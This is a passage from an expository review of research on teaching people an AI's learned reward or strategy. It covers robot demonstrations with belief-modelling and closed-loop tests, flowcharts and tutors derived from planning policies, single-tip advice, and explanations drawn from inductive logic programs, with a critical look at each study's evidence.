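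In the first experiment, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per world, with low, medium or maximum information. In theory, maximum information should work best, but people who received it drew the best route 61% of the time, compared with 65% for medium and 67% for low. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30, so differences at least this large would occur about 30% of the time if the amount of information made no difference). People also tended to rate demonstrations with more information as less informative.

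The second experiment tested staged difficulty, which educators call scaffolding. Each of 108 people saw five demonstrations per world, which went from easy to hard, went from hard to easy, or were all hard. Overall accuracy hardly differed (p = 0.98). On the hardest layouts, people who had seen only hard demonstrations did better than those who had seen easy ones first (46% against 34%), but the difference was barely significant. Reversing the order made almost no difference, so either staging doesn't matter much here or the area on the sphere is a poor measure of what people find difficult.

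How the demonstrations looked mattered more. Half the participants saw uncluttered yards in which each demonstration closely resembled the one before, so that a new patch of mud stood out as the reason for a new route. The other half saw cluttered, dissimilar yards. The first group scored 45% on the hardest layouts and the second scored 31%, but there was no reliable difference on the other layouts. Contrast may also help people follow a change in a policy. In an online experiment, *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) compared several ways of showing an agent's old and new behaviour side by side, and people judged the change more accurately when the pairs highlighted a salient contrast.

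### Demonstrations that contradict a likely belief

One weakness of the 2021 method is that it generates alternatives by changing one action in the robot's route and then letting the robot continue as well as it can. In the yard with the four-step detour, this can produce a route that avoids the mud at first and drives through it later, even though no reward in that world would justify that route. A person is more likely to compare the robot's route with a complete detour.

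Lee and colleagues therefore changed how the teacher picks each demonstration. The new method samples sets of weights the learner might believe are correct and works out the route she would expect under each one. It then chooses the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of her remaining beliefs. After seeing the two-step detour, for example, she knows that the robot is penalized for crossing mud but may think the penalty equals six steps. She would then expect the robot to take the four-step detour too, so showing it drive through the mud corrects her.

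The researchers also tried staging the lessons by feature, covering first mud and steps, then recharging and steps, and finally all three. They assigned 216 people to four groups, with and without each change, and excluded four of them for very poor performance. This time the three worlds were the yard, a skateboard world, and one with two kinds of costly tile.

| How the teacher chose demonstrations | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
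|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method, features together | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| 2021 method, features in stages | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Likely beliefs, features together | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Likely beliefs, features in stages | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Modelling the learner's beliefs made no significant difference overall (p = 0.49), and neither did staging by feature (p = 0.18). When the researchers combined the groups by method, people given the belief-based lessons did better on hard tests (44% against 37%) and worse on easy ones (83% against 90%). These lessons also took more mental effort.

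In the table, the loss on easy tests occurred only in the group that got belief-based demonstrations without stages, which suggests a narrower explanation. Left alone, that method would have finished in fewer demonstrations than the others, so each one probably contained too much information. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected. Staging may have prevented the problem, but the group that got both changes still did no better overall than people taught by the 2021 method.

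### Testing and correcting during the lesson

These lessons all followed a fixed plan, so a learner who misunderstood the second demonstration still got the third. Lee, Simmons and Admoni addressed this in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) by testing people and updating the model of the learner during the lesson.

The learner model is a particle filter, a large collection of guesses called particles. Each particle is one set of weights the learner might believe in, with a number for how plausible that set is. After a demonstration, particles that satisfy its inequality keep their plausibility, while the others lose more the further they are from satisfying it. None drops to zero at once, because the learner may not have understood the demonstration. A wrong test answer gives the teacher another inequality, based on the route the learner drew.

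An invented example uses four guesses about the penalty for mud. For simplicity, the teacher divides a guess's weight by five for every step by which the guess misses the inequality, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

| Learner may think mud costs | At the start | After the two-step detour (m ≥ 2) | After driving through (m ≤ 4) | After a wrong answer (m ≥ 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 25% | 6% | 14% | 0% |
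| 3 steps | 25% | 31% | 71% | 49% |
| 5 steps | 25% | 31% | 14% | 49% |
| 7 steps | 25% | 31% | 1% | 2% |

After two demonstrations, the teacher is fairly confident that the learner has the right idea. Then, in a test, the learner takes a four-step detour around a patch of mud, which makes sense only if she thinks the penalty for crossing mud is at least four steps. A guess of five steps is now as plausible as the correct one, so the teacher has a reason to show the upper limit again.

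The full loop works as follows:

1. The teacher picks a small lesson, such as the limits on the cost of mud, and demonstrates one limit at a time.
2. The learner predicts the robot's route in a yard that looks different and has distracting clutter.
3. If she is wrong, she sees the correct route beside her own, then a simple demonstration of the point she missed, then another test.
4. If she is wrong again, she gets only tests and corrections until she answers correctly.
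5. The teacher moves to the next lesson, and lessons on single trade-offs lead up to those that combine all three features.

The researchers recruited 206 people and compared three conditions, with 68 people in each after two exclusions. One group saw only demonstrations, another also got tests and corrections, and the third got the full loop. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every condition, 11 for the yard and 22 for the harder skateboard world. The researchers measured regret, the reward of the best route minus the reward of the learner's route, so a near miss adds less regret than a large error.

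Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full loop. Regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with demonstrations alone, a significant difference (p = 0.027) that came mostly from the skateboard world. This is the best evidence in this line of work that changing the teaching method helps people predict the robot's behavior.

The result is weaker evidence for the particle filter. The middle group didn't differ significantly from either of the others, but its average accounts for 0.13 of the 0.18 improvement, so ordinary practice with corrections may have produced most of the improvement. People who only watched demonstrations also never practised drawing routes before the final test. A better comparison would give everyone the same tests and the same number of extra demonstrations, but let the learner model choose the demonstrations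 for only half the people.

People in the three conditions didn't differ reliably in how well they felt they understood the robot, so ratings alone wouldn't have shown the improvement. In the skateboard world, people who got tests and corrections without further demonstrations rated the lesson as less usable than people who only watched did. Several said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

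### Explaining an answer and correcting someone else's mistake

Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to find the error. In research on decimals, pupils might correct someone who thinks 0.34 is larger than 0.9 because it has more digits. The benefit often appears only on a later test. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried this method with the robot lessons and added a delayed test, which the earlier experiments lacked.

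Narayan gave everyone the same master lesson, borrowed from Lee and colleagues, with demonstrations, tests, and corrections after wrong answers. The 14 people in the control group only drew the route in each test. Another 13 also explained their answer in writing, which is called self-explanation. The remaining 12 saw an erroneous example, a wrong route for the robot, and had to say what was wrong with it, draw a better route, and explain the new one. Narayan took the wrong routes from common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data, such as cutting through mud because the penalty seems smaller than the penalty for two steps.

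Everyone took a test straight after the lesson, and 30 of the 39 returned for another 24 to 36 hours later. The three groups didn't differ significantly in the number of best routes on either the immediate test (p = 0.528) or the delayed one (p = 0.873). On average, people who had explained answers or corrected errors did slightly better on the second test than on the first, while the control group did slightly worse. The thesis's abstract describes this as improved retention, but the changes didn't differ significantly between groups in either best routes (p = 0.590) or regret (p = 0.234), so the study provides no good evidence that either technique helped people remember.

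The study doesn't show that the techniques are useless either. Only 12 people returned in the control group, 8 in the self-explanation group and 10 in the erroneous-example group. By the approximation used earlier for group sizes, a comparison between groups this small would reliably detect only an effect of about d = 1.2 or more, which is very large for a short lesson. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40. Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group dropped out, against two in each of the others, so those who came back may not have been typical. Some participants also wrote very brief or nonsensical explanations, so they may not have done much explaining.

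### When people don't learn as the model assumes

The written explanations also show how people were thinking. Narayan classed 15 of the 25 people who wrote them as reasoning mainly about costs and trade-offs, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes. These people generally predicted the robot's behavior better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. Narayan suggests encouraging this kind of reasoning, but the causation may be reversed, since someone who has worked out the trade-off can more easily write about it.

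Other learners imitate the demonstrations they have seen. One participant in the 2021 experiments said the main effort was "memorizing the patterns of each level/stage". Someone who learns this way from the two-step detour may conclude that the robot avoids mud, and will be wrong when the detour is longer. Imitation might also explain why people who saw only hard demonstrations did best on hard tests, which resembled what they had just watched. Lee and colleagues found more comments about trade-offs than about copying, but they note that their tutorial may have encouraged this by telling people that the reward was a weighted combination of features.

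Subtle cases remained difficult under every method. No group in the 2021 experiments averaged more than 50% on the hardest layouts, and the best group in 2022 reached 45%. Many of these layouts require exact arithmetic, because the best route beats the next by only a step or two. A learner may fail because she has the wrong weights, or because she has the right ones and adds up the route incorrectly. The routes she draws don't show which mistake she made. Sanneman and Shah propose also asking people which features matter and how much, which would help distinguish the two. More demonstrations of the trade-off won't help a learner whose problem is the arithmetic.

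The worlds in these experiments were also very small. In Narayan's version, the yard was four squares by three and the skateboard world six by five. The researchers told people which features counted, and replaced mud and charging stations with coloured shapes so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. This kept the experiment controlled, but a worker with a real robot has to discover which features matter as well as how much each one matters. The researchers also chose the weights themselves, so the robot had no knowledge that they lacked.

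The approach works best when the reward is hard to learn and planning from it is easy. Chess is the opposite, because every player knows the goal is to win, but planning how to win is hard. A player who watches the queen retreat to c1 needs to learn why the retreat helps White win, and a more precise estimate of the reward would not help her understand that.

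## Turning a learned strategy into rules, tips and practice

When people know the goal but plan badly, a machine can teach them how to plan. Thinking takes time, so the best plan isn't always worth finding. Falk Lieder and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen therefore treat each step of thinking as an action that carries a penalty. A computer finds the policy that earns the highest reward after subtracting these penalties, and the researchers teach that policy to people. An agent following this policy chooses what to look at next and when to stop looking.

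The group scores a planning strategy by its "resource-rationality":

score = expected reward of the chosen plan − (cost of one look × expected number of looks)

People's planning can't be observed directly, so *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) uses a game in which people plan by clicking. Players help a monkey climb a tree along one of six paths, each three steps long. Every location on the tree hides a gain or a loss. Before choosing a path, a player can pay $1 to click on any location and see its value. Each click stands for one thought, so a teacher can see from the clicks where the planning goes wrong.

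### When to stop looking

In one version of the game, each of the six end points hides −48, −24, 24 or 48 dollars with equal probability. The earlier steps hide at most $8 either way and can be ignored for now. An unopened end point is worth zero on average, so a player who hasn't clicked yet can expect nothing from any path. If she opens one and finds a loss, she can take a different path. The first click is therefore worth

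¼ × 24 + ¼ × 48 − 1 = 17 dollars

Suppose she finds 24. Only a 48 would now be an improvement, so another click is worth

¼ × (48 − 24) − 1 = 5 dollars

and she should keep looking. Once she finds 48, no other end point can be better, and another click would only lose her the fee. A player who follows this rule makes about 3.3 clicks on average. If each click cost $7, the second sum would come to −1, and she should settle for 24.

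The calculation is easy because it ignores half of the tree. The whole game has 12 locations, and Skirzyński and colleagues count over 16 million possible states of a player's knowledge. At this size, they could compute the best policy exactly with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final decisions. Larger games need reinforcement learning to find an approximate answer. Either way, the result is a list of what to click in each state, which is too long for any player to read or remember.

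### From a policy to a flowchart

Skirzyński and colleagues' method, AI-Interpret, looks for a short rule that earns nearly as much as the policy. The researchers ran the policy on 64 games and recorded its clicks. They also built a vocabulary of 14,206 yes-or-no statements that might describe a click, such as "the location is on the highest level among those still unopened." The program then grouped the recorded clicks by which statements were true of them and searched for a short logical formula that would pick the policy's clicks and reject worse ones.

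The search often fails because a good policy does odd things in rare situations, and no short formula covers them. When it fails, AI-Interpret discards the group of clicks that is hardest to describe and tries again. It accepts a formula only if following it earns enough in 100,000 simulated games, and the researchers set that threshold at about 70% of the policy's score. They then translated the formula by hand into flowchart questions and adjusted the wording after trying it on people.

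Discarding the right clicks was essential. AI-Interpret found a usable rule in all 120 runs on four kinds of game. A version that discarded clicks at random succeeded in 40 runs, and the original method, which kept every click, succeeded in 26. On average, AI-Interpret's rules were based on 59% of the policy's recorded clicks but earned 87% of its reward, which means that many of the policy's clicks made little difference to the result.

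The researchers tested three flowcharts on people. When the end points vary most, the player opens end points until she finds a 48, as in the rule worked out above. When the first step varies most, she opens all the first-step locations and then moves. When every step varies equally, she opens first-step or second-step locations on the most promising path until she finds a 10, opens the two end points beyond it, and then either stops or returns to the lower steps.

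| Where rewards vary most | Full policy | Flowchart, followed perfectly | People with the flowchart (median) | People without it (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 39.97 | 39.17 | 36.80 | 33.25 |
| First step | 30.14 | 28.47 | 24.45 | 22.85 |
| Equally at every step | 9.33 | 7.03 | 6.20 | 4.00 |

The three flowcharts achieve 98%, 94% and 75% of the policy's score. Skirzyński and colleagues say all three perform almost as well as the policy, which overstates the last result. Each group had 59 to 79 players. The flowchart raised scores significantly in the first and last rows but not in the middle one, where people already tend to check the nearest rewards and had less to learn.

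The table also shows how the remaining points were lost. In the game where every step varied equally, simplifying the policy lost 2.30 points, while people's departures from the flowchart lost only about 0.83. A more detailed rule might have helped there, if people could have followed it. In the other two games, people's departures lost more points than the simplification did, so a more accurate rule would have been little use. A designer can't see this difference by comparing only the policy with the rule.

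### Following a flowchart is not the same as learning it

Players could consult the flowchart throughout the test, so the experiments don't show how well they would have played after it was taken away.

The researchers also measured how often people's clicks agreed with the flowchart, and treated agreement as a sign of understanding. Median agreement rose from 47% to 74% in the game where the last step matters most, from 45% to 66% where the first step does, and from 34% to 54% in the remaining game. But the people with flowcharts were told to follow them and earned a bonus for doing so, whereas the control group earned a bonus for its score. Agreement is therefore better evidence of compliance than of understanding, since someone can answer "Is it on the highest level?" and click accordingly without knowing why the highest level matters.

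Even with the flowchart available and money depending on compliance, only 48%, 37% and 25% of people reached 80% agreement. The group with the longest rule had also gone through extensive training in its terms. The experiment lasted 51 minutes on average, and the researchers had excluded a fifth of the people they recruited for needing too many attempts at the quizzes.

A fourth experiment compared flowcharts with feedback. After each round, the feedback group learned whether their first move was on the best path, and had to wait if it wasn't. Across the three games, the median score was 20.10 for the 214 people with flowcharts and 14.25 for the 226 people with feedback. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that flowcharts improve decisions more than conventional training does. That is fair if the two are compared as aids, but it doesn't show that flowcharts teach better. The feedback group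 was still working out a strategy during the ten rounds that counted, while the flowchart group had one beside the game. The feedback was also poor instruction because it judged the move and not the clicks that led to it.

### Demonstrations for larger problems

The group built tutors, programs that teach people to plan and then let them play without an aid on the screen. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) used a game about routing an aeroplane through a network of airports. Each flight makes a profit or a loss, and the player can pay $1 to look it up.

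A network of this kind can be too large for the earlier methods, so the researchers split the problem. The program first learns to choose a destination by looking only at destinations, then learns to plan a route to the one it has chosen. With M destinations and N steps to each, it compares M + N possible looks instead of M × N. Within eight hours of computing, their earlier reinforcement learning method could handle 36 locations and the new one 540.

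The resulting strategy is to check destinations until one is good enough, then work backwards from it, dropping any route as soon as it shows a large loss. In four versions of the game, this strategy averaged between 109 and 206 points, while people who hadn't been taught it averaged between 39 and 125. People can carry out every step of the strategy, so the untaught players just didn't know that planning in this order works well.

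Splitting the problem can also sacrifice performance for simplicity, but it does so during the search for a strategy. It did not measurably reduce performance when destinations varied more than the flights on the way. When destinations varied only about a third as much as the flights, the split strategy earned 10% less than one found without the restriction.

Everyone knows the reward in this game, and the demonstrations show how to plan, unlike those of the robot in the muddy yard, which were meant to reveal its reward. Consul and colleagues divided 168 people equally among four kinds of training for a game with ten destinations. One group watched the tutor choose a destination three times, plan a route three times and carry out the whole strategy four times. Another watched ten demonstrations in a game with only two destinations, the most the older method could handle. A third group practised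 on a small three-step game with feedback on every click, and the fourth practised flight planning on their own. Everyone then played 15 rounds without help.

The people who had seen the full strategy averaged 204 points a round, against 177 for those who practised alone and 167 for those who had feedback on the small game. The advantage over solitary practice was statistically significant but fairly small (d = 0.30). Familiarity with the game can't explain this advantage, because the control group also practised. Neither of the other two tutors raised scores significantly above those from solitary practice.

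The 2021 result mainly shows the value of training people on the problem they will face. It doesn't show that demonstrations teach better than feedback, because the feedback group trained on a much smaller problem. Consul and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lieder and others in which videos of the best clicks taught people as well as immediate feedback did.

### A strategy with one step missing

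A second experiment by Consul and colleagues shows how a simplification can fail badly. Every route to a destination now passed through one airport with a 10% chance of a loss of 1,500 points, and checking an airport deducted ten points. The best strategy was to pick a destination, check the risky airport on the way, and switch to another destination if the check revealed the loss.

In simulation, the strategy that could switch destinations averaged 51 points. A version that always kept its first destination averaged −80, about the same as untaught people. The simpler version is still sensible in most rounds, but it cannot respond to the one event that determines the average.

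The analysis included 169 of the 201 people recruited. Those who saw demonstrations with switching did significantly better in five unaided rounds than all three comparison groups. Their advantage was d = 0.51 over people who had only practised, and d = 0.72 over people who had watched the version without switching. The larger gap suggests that watching the incomplete strategy may have hurt people's performance, perhaps by steering them away from a check they might otherwise have made.

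AI-Interpret could make the same kind of mistake, since it discards behaviour that is hard to describe. Its simulated games offer some protection, because a rule that ignored a common disaster would score too low to pass. A rule that ignored a rare disaster could still pass, because the threshold applies to the average score, so the designer may also want to set a limit on the worst outcomes.

### Feedback on every choice

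Looking something up rarely settles the matter in real life. A timetable gives only an estimate of when the bus will come. Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2024), in *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments*, changed the flight game so that each look at an airport gives a noisy estimate of its value, and a player can look again to improve it. Each new observation moves the current estimate according to how reliable the two are:

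new estimate = (reliability of old estimate × old estimate + reliability of observation × observation) ÷ (sum of the two reliabilities)

Suppose a player's estimate for an airport is 10 and she makes an equally reliable observation of 50. Her estimate rises to 30 and is now twice as reliable as a single observation. If a second observation is 60, her estimate becomes (2 × 30 + 60) ÷ 3 = 40.

The number of possible looks is no longer limited by the number of airports, so the researchers used a shortcut similar to the calculation for the monkey. For each airport, the program multiplies the chance that one more look would change the choice of route by the average improvement if it did, then subtracts the cost of the look. It makes the look with the highest value and stops when no look is worth its cost. Because the program considers only one look at a time, it can stop too early when two looks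 would be valuable together but neither is valuable alone. The researchers later added a correction for this, but the version they taught to people lacked it and scored about 5.6 points lower in simulation.

The shortcut takes about 0.03 seconds per choice, so a tutor can respond to every click. Training began with eight airports and a choice between two looks, one of which was the best available. It moved on to 16 airports with three looks to choose from, then 30 with four, and finally the full 60. After a poor choice, the program highlighted the right one and made the learner wait three seconds. If the learner tried to stop too early, the wait was longer, in proportion to the value of the planning still to be done.

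Heindrich and colleagues recruited 330 people for a preregistered experiment, whose plan they published in advance, and excluded 37. Each person trained with this tutor, a dummy tutor or no tutor. All three groups practiced for 12 rounds on progressively larger networks, with the same sizes for each group, and the dummy tutor gave as many demonstrations and rounds of feedback as the real one. Everyone then played ten rounds without help on the full network. The researchers report that the real tutor substantially improved people's decisions.

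This is a better test of teaching than the flowchart experiments because people played without the aid and were scored on the reward they earned in the game instead of their agreement with the program. The dummy tutor also makes it less likely that people improved just because a program was reacting to them. The design doesn't show which part of the lesson mattered, though, because people with the real tutor got both good demonstrations and feedback on their own choices.

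### Choosing a project

In *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, Heindrich and Lieder (2024) then applied the approach to a decision that organisations face. They modelled a manager who must pick one of several projects. Each project has a score on several criteria, weighted by importance, but the manager doesn't know the scores. She can ask experts a limited number of questions to get ratings, and the experts differ in reliability and price.

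The program again estimates what each question is worth. In an invented example, project A has an expected score of 3.6 and project B 3.4. A cheap expert has a 30% chance of giving a rating that would raise B to 4.0, which is 0.4 more than A. Asking this expert is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 0.07 after a fee equivalent to 0.05. A better expert has a 40% chance of giving such a rating, which is worth 0.16, but charges 0.10, leaving 0.06. The manager should therefore ask the cheap expert, even though the other gives better advice.

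Heindrich and Lieder based the task on a selection problem that a financial institution had faced. They taught the strategy to about 100 people and compared them with two control groups. The tutor significantly improved people's decision strategies in simulated selection problems, but the study did not test it in a company. The program also took the importance of each criterion as given. A manager who weights profit and public image wrongly could learn to ask good questions and still pick the wrong project, and the tutor could not detect the mistake.

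### One tip for a kitchen

A flowchart describes a whole strategy, including the parts people already follow. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) instead looked for the single piece of advice that would help people most. They mention experienced doctors who have learned to order lab tests as early as possible. The advice fits in one sentence, but a doctor may take years to discover it because many other things affect how long a patient waits.

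The experiments used a game in which players manage a virtual kitchen. A player assigns the steps of each burger order to three workers with different abilities and tries to finish the orders quickly. Giving a free worker a job he does slowly may be worse than leaving him idle until a suitable job comes up.

The researchers trained a neural network to play the game by reinforcement learning, and used records of people's games to estimate how people play. A tip has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". They wanted

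best tip = the tip ρ that maximises J(π_H ⊕ ρ)

Here π_H is the way people play now, π_H ⊕ ρ is the same play except that people follow the tip whenever its condition holds, and J is the average total reward. The researchers can't calculate J(π_H ⊕ ρ) directly from existing records, because a player who follows a new tip ends up in situations that earlier players rarely reached. Testing every tip on people would cost too much, so they approximate the improvement from the records and the trained policy.

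Correcting a rare mistake can save more time than correcting the most frequent difference between people and the policy, though the latter is simpler. In an invented example, players make one mistake in 60% of games, which adds one unit of time, and another in 20% of games, which adds eight. Correcting the rarer mistake would save an average of 1.6 units a game, compared with 0.6 for the common one.

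Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned online participants to different conditions. In the normal version of the game, people played the same kitchen three times. In the disrupted version, they played two rounds with the chef and then four without him, so they had to abandon habits they had just formed. According to the paper, people who received the algorithm's tip did substantially better than those who received none, and better than those who received tips chosen in other ways.

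People followed the tips to varying degrees. The formula assumes that everyone follows them, because the researchers found compliance hard to predict before offering a tip. This assumption could lead a designer to choose the wrong tip. If 30% of players adopt a tip that would save ten units, it saves three on average, while a tip that would save only five saves four on average if 80% adopt it. A designer who can run a small trial would avoid this problem by measuring adoption for the best few candidates.

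As players gained experience, they improved in ways that went beyond the tip's literal wording. Bastani and colleagues take this as a sign that players weren't following the tip blindly and increasingly understood why it mattered. They also say that the approach worked as long as people could understand both a tip and its rationale. The extra improvements are better evidence of understanding than agreement with a flowchart, because the tip didn't tell players to make them. However, each round repeated the same kitchen, so players may have discovered these improvements by learning that kitchen well. Moving them to a new kitchen with different workers would help separate the two explanations.

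### How simple the advice should be

A designer can control how much detail to leave out of a rule, but can't calculate how well people will follow it. The flowchart results suggest starting with a short rule and measuring how much is lost by simplifying the policy and how much by people following the rule imperfectly. If people follow the rule well but the policy still earns much more than they do, the designer can add a condition and test the rule again. If they follow it badly, a clearer rule or more practice will probably help more than a rule that would earn more if followed perfectly.

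Work that stops at a readable rule does not measure the second loss. For example, *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) expresses chess strategies as logical rules but leaves their effect on players to future research.

Learners also can't tell from a rule alone when it stops applying. "Open end points until you find a 48" is right when a click costs $1 and wrong when it costs $7. At the higher price, a player who has only memorised the rule would keep clicking, while one who understands that each click must be worth its fee would settle for 24. Changing the fee after the lesson would be an easy way to tell these players apart, but neither the flowchart experiments nor the flight-planning experiments included this test. The feedback in these tutors identifies the better click without explaining why it is better, so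 learners have to work out the reason themselves.

Evidence is mixed on whether people can transfer the strategies they learn to new environments. Consul and colleagues report that in the earlier experiments by Lieder and others, people remembered the strategies and used them in new environments with a similar structure. Skirzyński and colleagues, discussing the same line of work, say that people who learn from feedback tend to understand a strategy only as it applies to the training environment. They suggest adding flowcharts to the tutors to make the general principle explicit.

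The 2021 flight experiment gives some support to this more cautious view. People who watched demonstrations with two destinations did no better when they faced ten than people who had practised alone, although the strategy for two destinations also starts by checking where to go. Two destinations may be too few to show why checking first matters. The flowchart and flight-planning studies tested people in the same session as the lesson, so they did not measure whether people remembered it later.

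## Explaining learned logic programs, and when explanation harms learning

The planning researchers first computed a policy, then searched for a short rule that performed nearly as well. Inductive logic programming doesn't need the second step because it learns rules directly. Its output already meets the symbolic requirement in Michie's grades, so experimenters can immediately test whether the rules teach people anything.

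### From facts to a rule

The system receives background facts, examples of a relation and counterexamples. It searches for rules that, combined with the facts, imply every example and no counterexample. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) uses a family tree in which Jake and Matilda are the father and mother of Alice and John, Alice is the mother of Ted, and John is the father of Harry. Suppose the system has to learn a relation p that links both Jake and Matilda to both Ted and Harry, but not Jake to Alice.

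"X is the father of Y" fails because it would include Jake and Alice. "X is the father of someone who is the father of Y" covers Jake and Harry but misses the other three pairs. With only fathers and mothers to work with, the system needs four rules, one for each combination. It can manage with three if it invents a relation, q:

- q(X, Y) if X is the father of Y
- q(X, Y) if X is the mother of Y
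- p(X, Y) if q(X, Z) and q(Z, Y)

A person would call q "parent" and p "grandparent". Defining "great-grandparent" takes eight rules without q and still only three with it. Metagol, the system in this study, finds such rules by filling in templates like "P(X, Y) if Q(X, Z) and R(Z, Y)" with existing or new relations.

A shorter rule isn't necessarily easier for a person to use. Muggleton and colleagues asked 78 students who knew Prolog, a logic programming language, seven questions about each of four family relations. Some students saw rules shortened by a helper predicate, q, which meant "parent". Including q gave no general advantage. There was a hint of one (p = 0.09) only for great-grandparents, when the relations had meaningless names and the students answered the questions before trying to name them. Students who correctly named the grandparent relation averaged 6.6 correct answers,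 against 5.0 for those who named it wrongly. Recognising q as "parent" may have helped them, but students who already understood the rules may also have found the relation easier to name.

### A rule that students could use but not find

For the first test of Michie's comparison, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the family tree as an invented chemistry in which "grandparent" became "exothermic". They randomly assigned 43 students with a background in Prolog to two groups. The 22 students in one group studied examples, tried to state the rule, and answered seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven equivalent questions. The other 21 did an unrelated task instead, then saw the rules.

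Only one of the 22 worked out the correct rule, and the researchers left this student out of the scores. The others averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven from the examples alone and 5.24 after seeing the rules. The students who went straight to the rules averaged 4.33, so practice on the first set of questions can't explain the improvement. The explanatory effect between the two groups is 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 questions. Including the excluded student would reduce it to about 2.3, which is still large.

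This is good evidence that some rules are hard to discover but easy to apply. It's less clear how much the students learned. The researchers define comprehension as being able to use a rule without seeing it again, but in the family-tree experiment the rules appeared again beside the questions, and the article doesn't say that the chemistry test was different. The students could also read Prolog, which most people can't.

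### The Island Game

The next trial taught a strategy to people without that training. Ai first tried Noughts and Crosses with three groups and found no consistent effect, probably because many of the adults already played it well. Ai then switched to the Island Game, which has the same structure but looks different. Nine territories lie on three islands, each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

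A logic program learned how to win by playing. Its background knowledge included the idea of a pair, meaning two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free. It learned three rules:

- To win in one move, take the territory that completes a set.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and that leaves you able to win in two afterwards.

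Players looked for the best move in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then tried 15 more, rotated or flipped versions of the first set. In training, everyone chose between two moves and learned which was right. One group also saw text and pictures that explained why. The analysis included 58 of the 90 people recruited online, 29 in each group, all with middling scores on the first test.

| Type of position | Clauses in the learned rule | Effort to apply it, compared with a basic solution | Result |
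|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one | 1 | Same | No benefit |
| Win in two | 2 | Lower | Explanations helped (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | 7 | Lower | Scores fell after explanations (p = 0.005) |

### Why an explanation might do harm

In Ai's account of these results, an explanation is useful only if its rule is small enough to learn and applying the rule takes less effort than solving the problem without it.

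The size limit treats learning as a search through possible rules. If each clause uses one of m templates and has up to j conditions, and there are p relations to choose from, the number of possible programs with n clauses is

(m × p^(1 + j))ⁿ

The Island Game program had four templates, two relations and at most two conditions, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities for each clause. That makes 1,024 possible programs with two clauses, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. Ai estimated from people's written descriptions of their strategies that the online participants could handle about two clauses and a small group of students about four, so the seven-clause rule is beyond both groups.

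Ai measures effort by adding up the symbols a person would have to keep track of at each step. A board counts as ten symbols, one for the board and one for each square, and working out a single move counts as 34. The rule for winning in two saves effort because a player can count pairs on the board instead of checking every reply. The rule for winning in one saves no effort, since the player would have done the same thing without it.

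A rule harms learning if it is too large, but only fails to help if it is small and saves no effort. In later work, Ai and colleagues combine the two limits, describing explanations as counterproductive when their content exceeds the effort of solving the problem unaided. This simpler version fits the win-in-three result less well, because that rule would save effort if anyone could learn it.

Ai suggests that learning only part of the rule made people play worse. A player who remembers "make exactly one pair" but forgets the rest may confidently choose a move that makes a pair but doesn't help her win. Without the explanation, she might have looked ahead and found a better move.

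The account is plausible, but this trial can't test it properly. Ai estimated the size limit from participants in the same study, and the trial used only three kinds of position. The win-in-three positions were also the hardest to analyse and had the longest explanations, so many other accounts would fit equally well. To test the account fairly, researchers would need to predict which new rules will help or harm learning before anyone studies them.

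People also seem to have improved at winning in two moves without being able to state the rule. Only 2 of the 37 strategy descriptions from the explanation group gave both conditions clearly, compared with 1 of 33 from the self-study group. Some players may not have bothered to write a full answer.

### Teaching merging before sorting

If a rule is too large, a teacher can divide it into parts and teach one part first. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tried this with merge sort, an efficient way to put a list in order. Merging combines two ordered lists by repeatedly comparing their first items and taking the smaller. To sort 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, merge sort merges neighbouring items to get 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3, merges the first two lists into 2–4–5–6, then merges that with 1–3. This takes nine comparisons.

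A logic program learned to merge and to sort. Once it had a rule for merging, it needed three clauses for sorting instead of five. The researchers hoped that learning to merge would similarly simplify sorting for people.

In the trial, people used a balance scale to sort fruit by weight without seeing the weights. Half the participants trained on merging first and half on sorting first, and half of each group saw explanations of merging based on the learned rules. Nobody saw explanations of sorting. The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the results of the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were within one standard deviation of the average, which left 19 or 20 in each of the four groups. The final test had eight sorting problems, scored by how closely each answer matched the correct order.

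People who had learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, so the only evidence of benefit concerns the order of the lessons.

Some of the advantage of training on merging first may come from recent practice, though, because everyone took the sorting test last. People who trained on merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had since moved on to merging. Repeating the sorting practice for everyone just before the test would have helped to rule this out.

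Ai and colleagues also claim that people rediscovered efficient sorting strategies. They compared the order in which people weighed the fruit with the steps of 24 sorting algorithms. The table gives the share of attempts that matched merge sort.

| Lesson order and explanations | Sorting practice | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | 0% | 2.5% |
| Merging first, without explanations | 2.5% | 10% |
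| Sorting first, with explanations | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Sorting first, without explanations | 2.6% | 5.3% |
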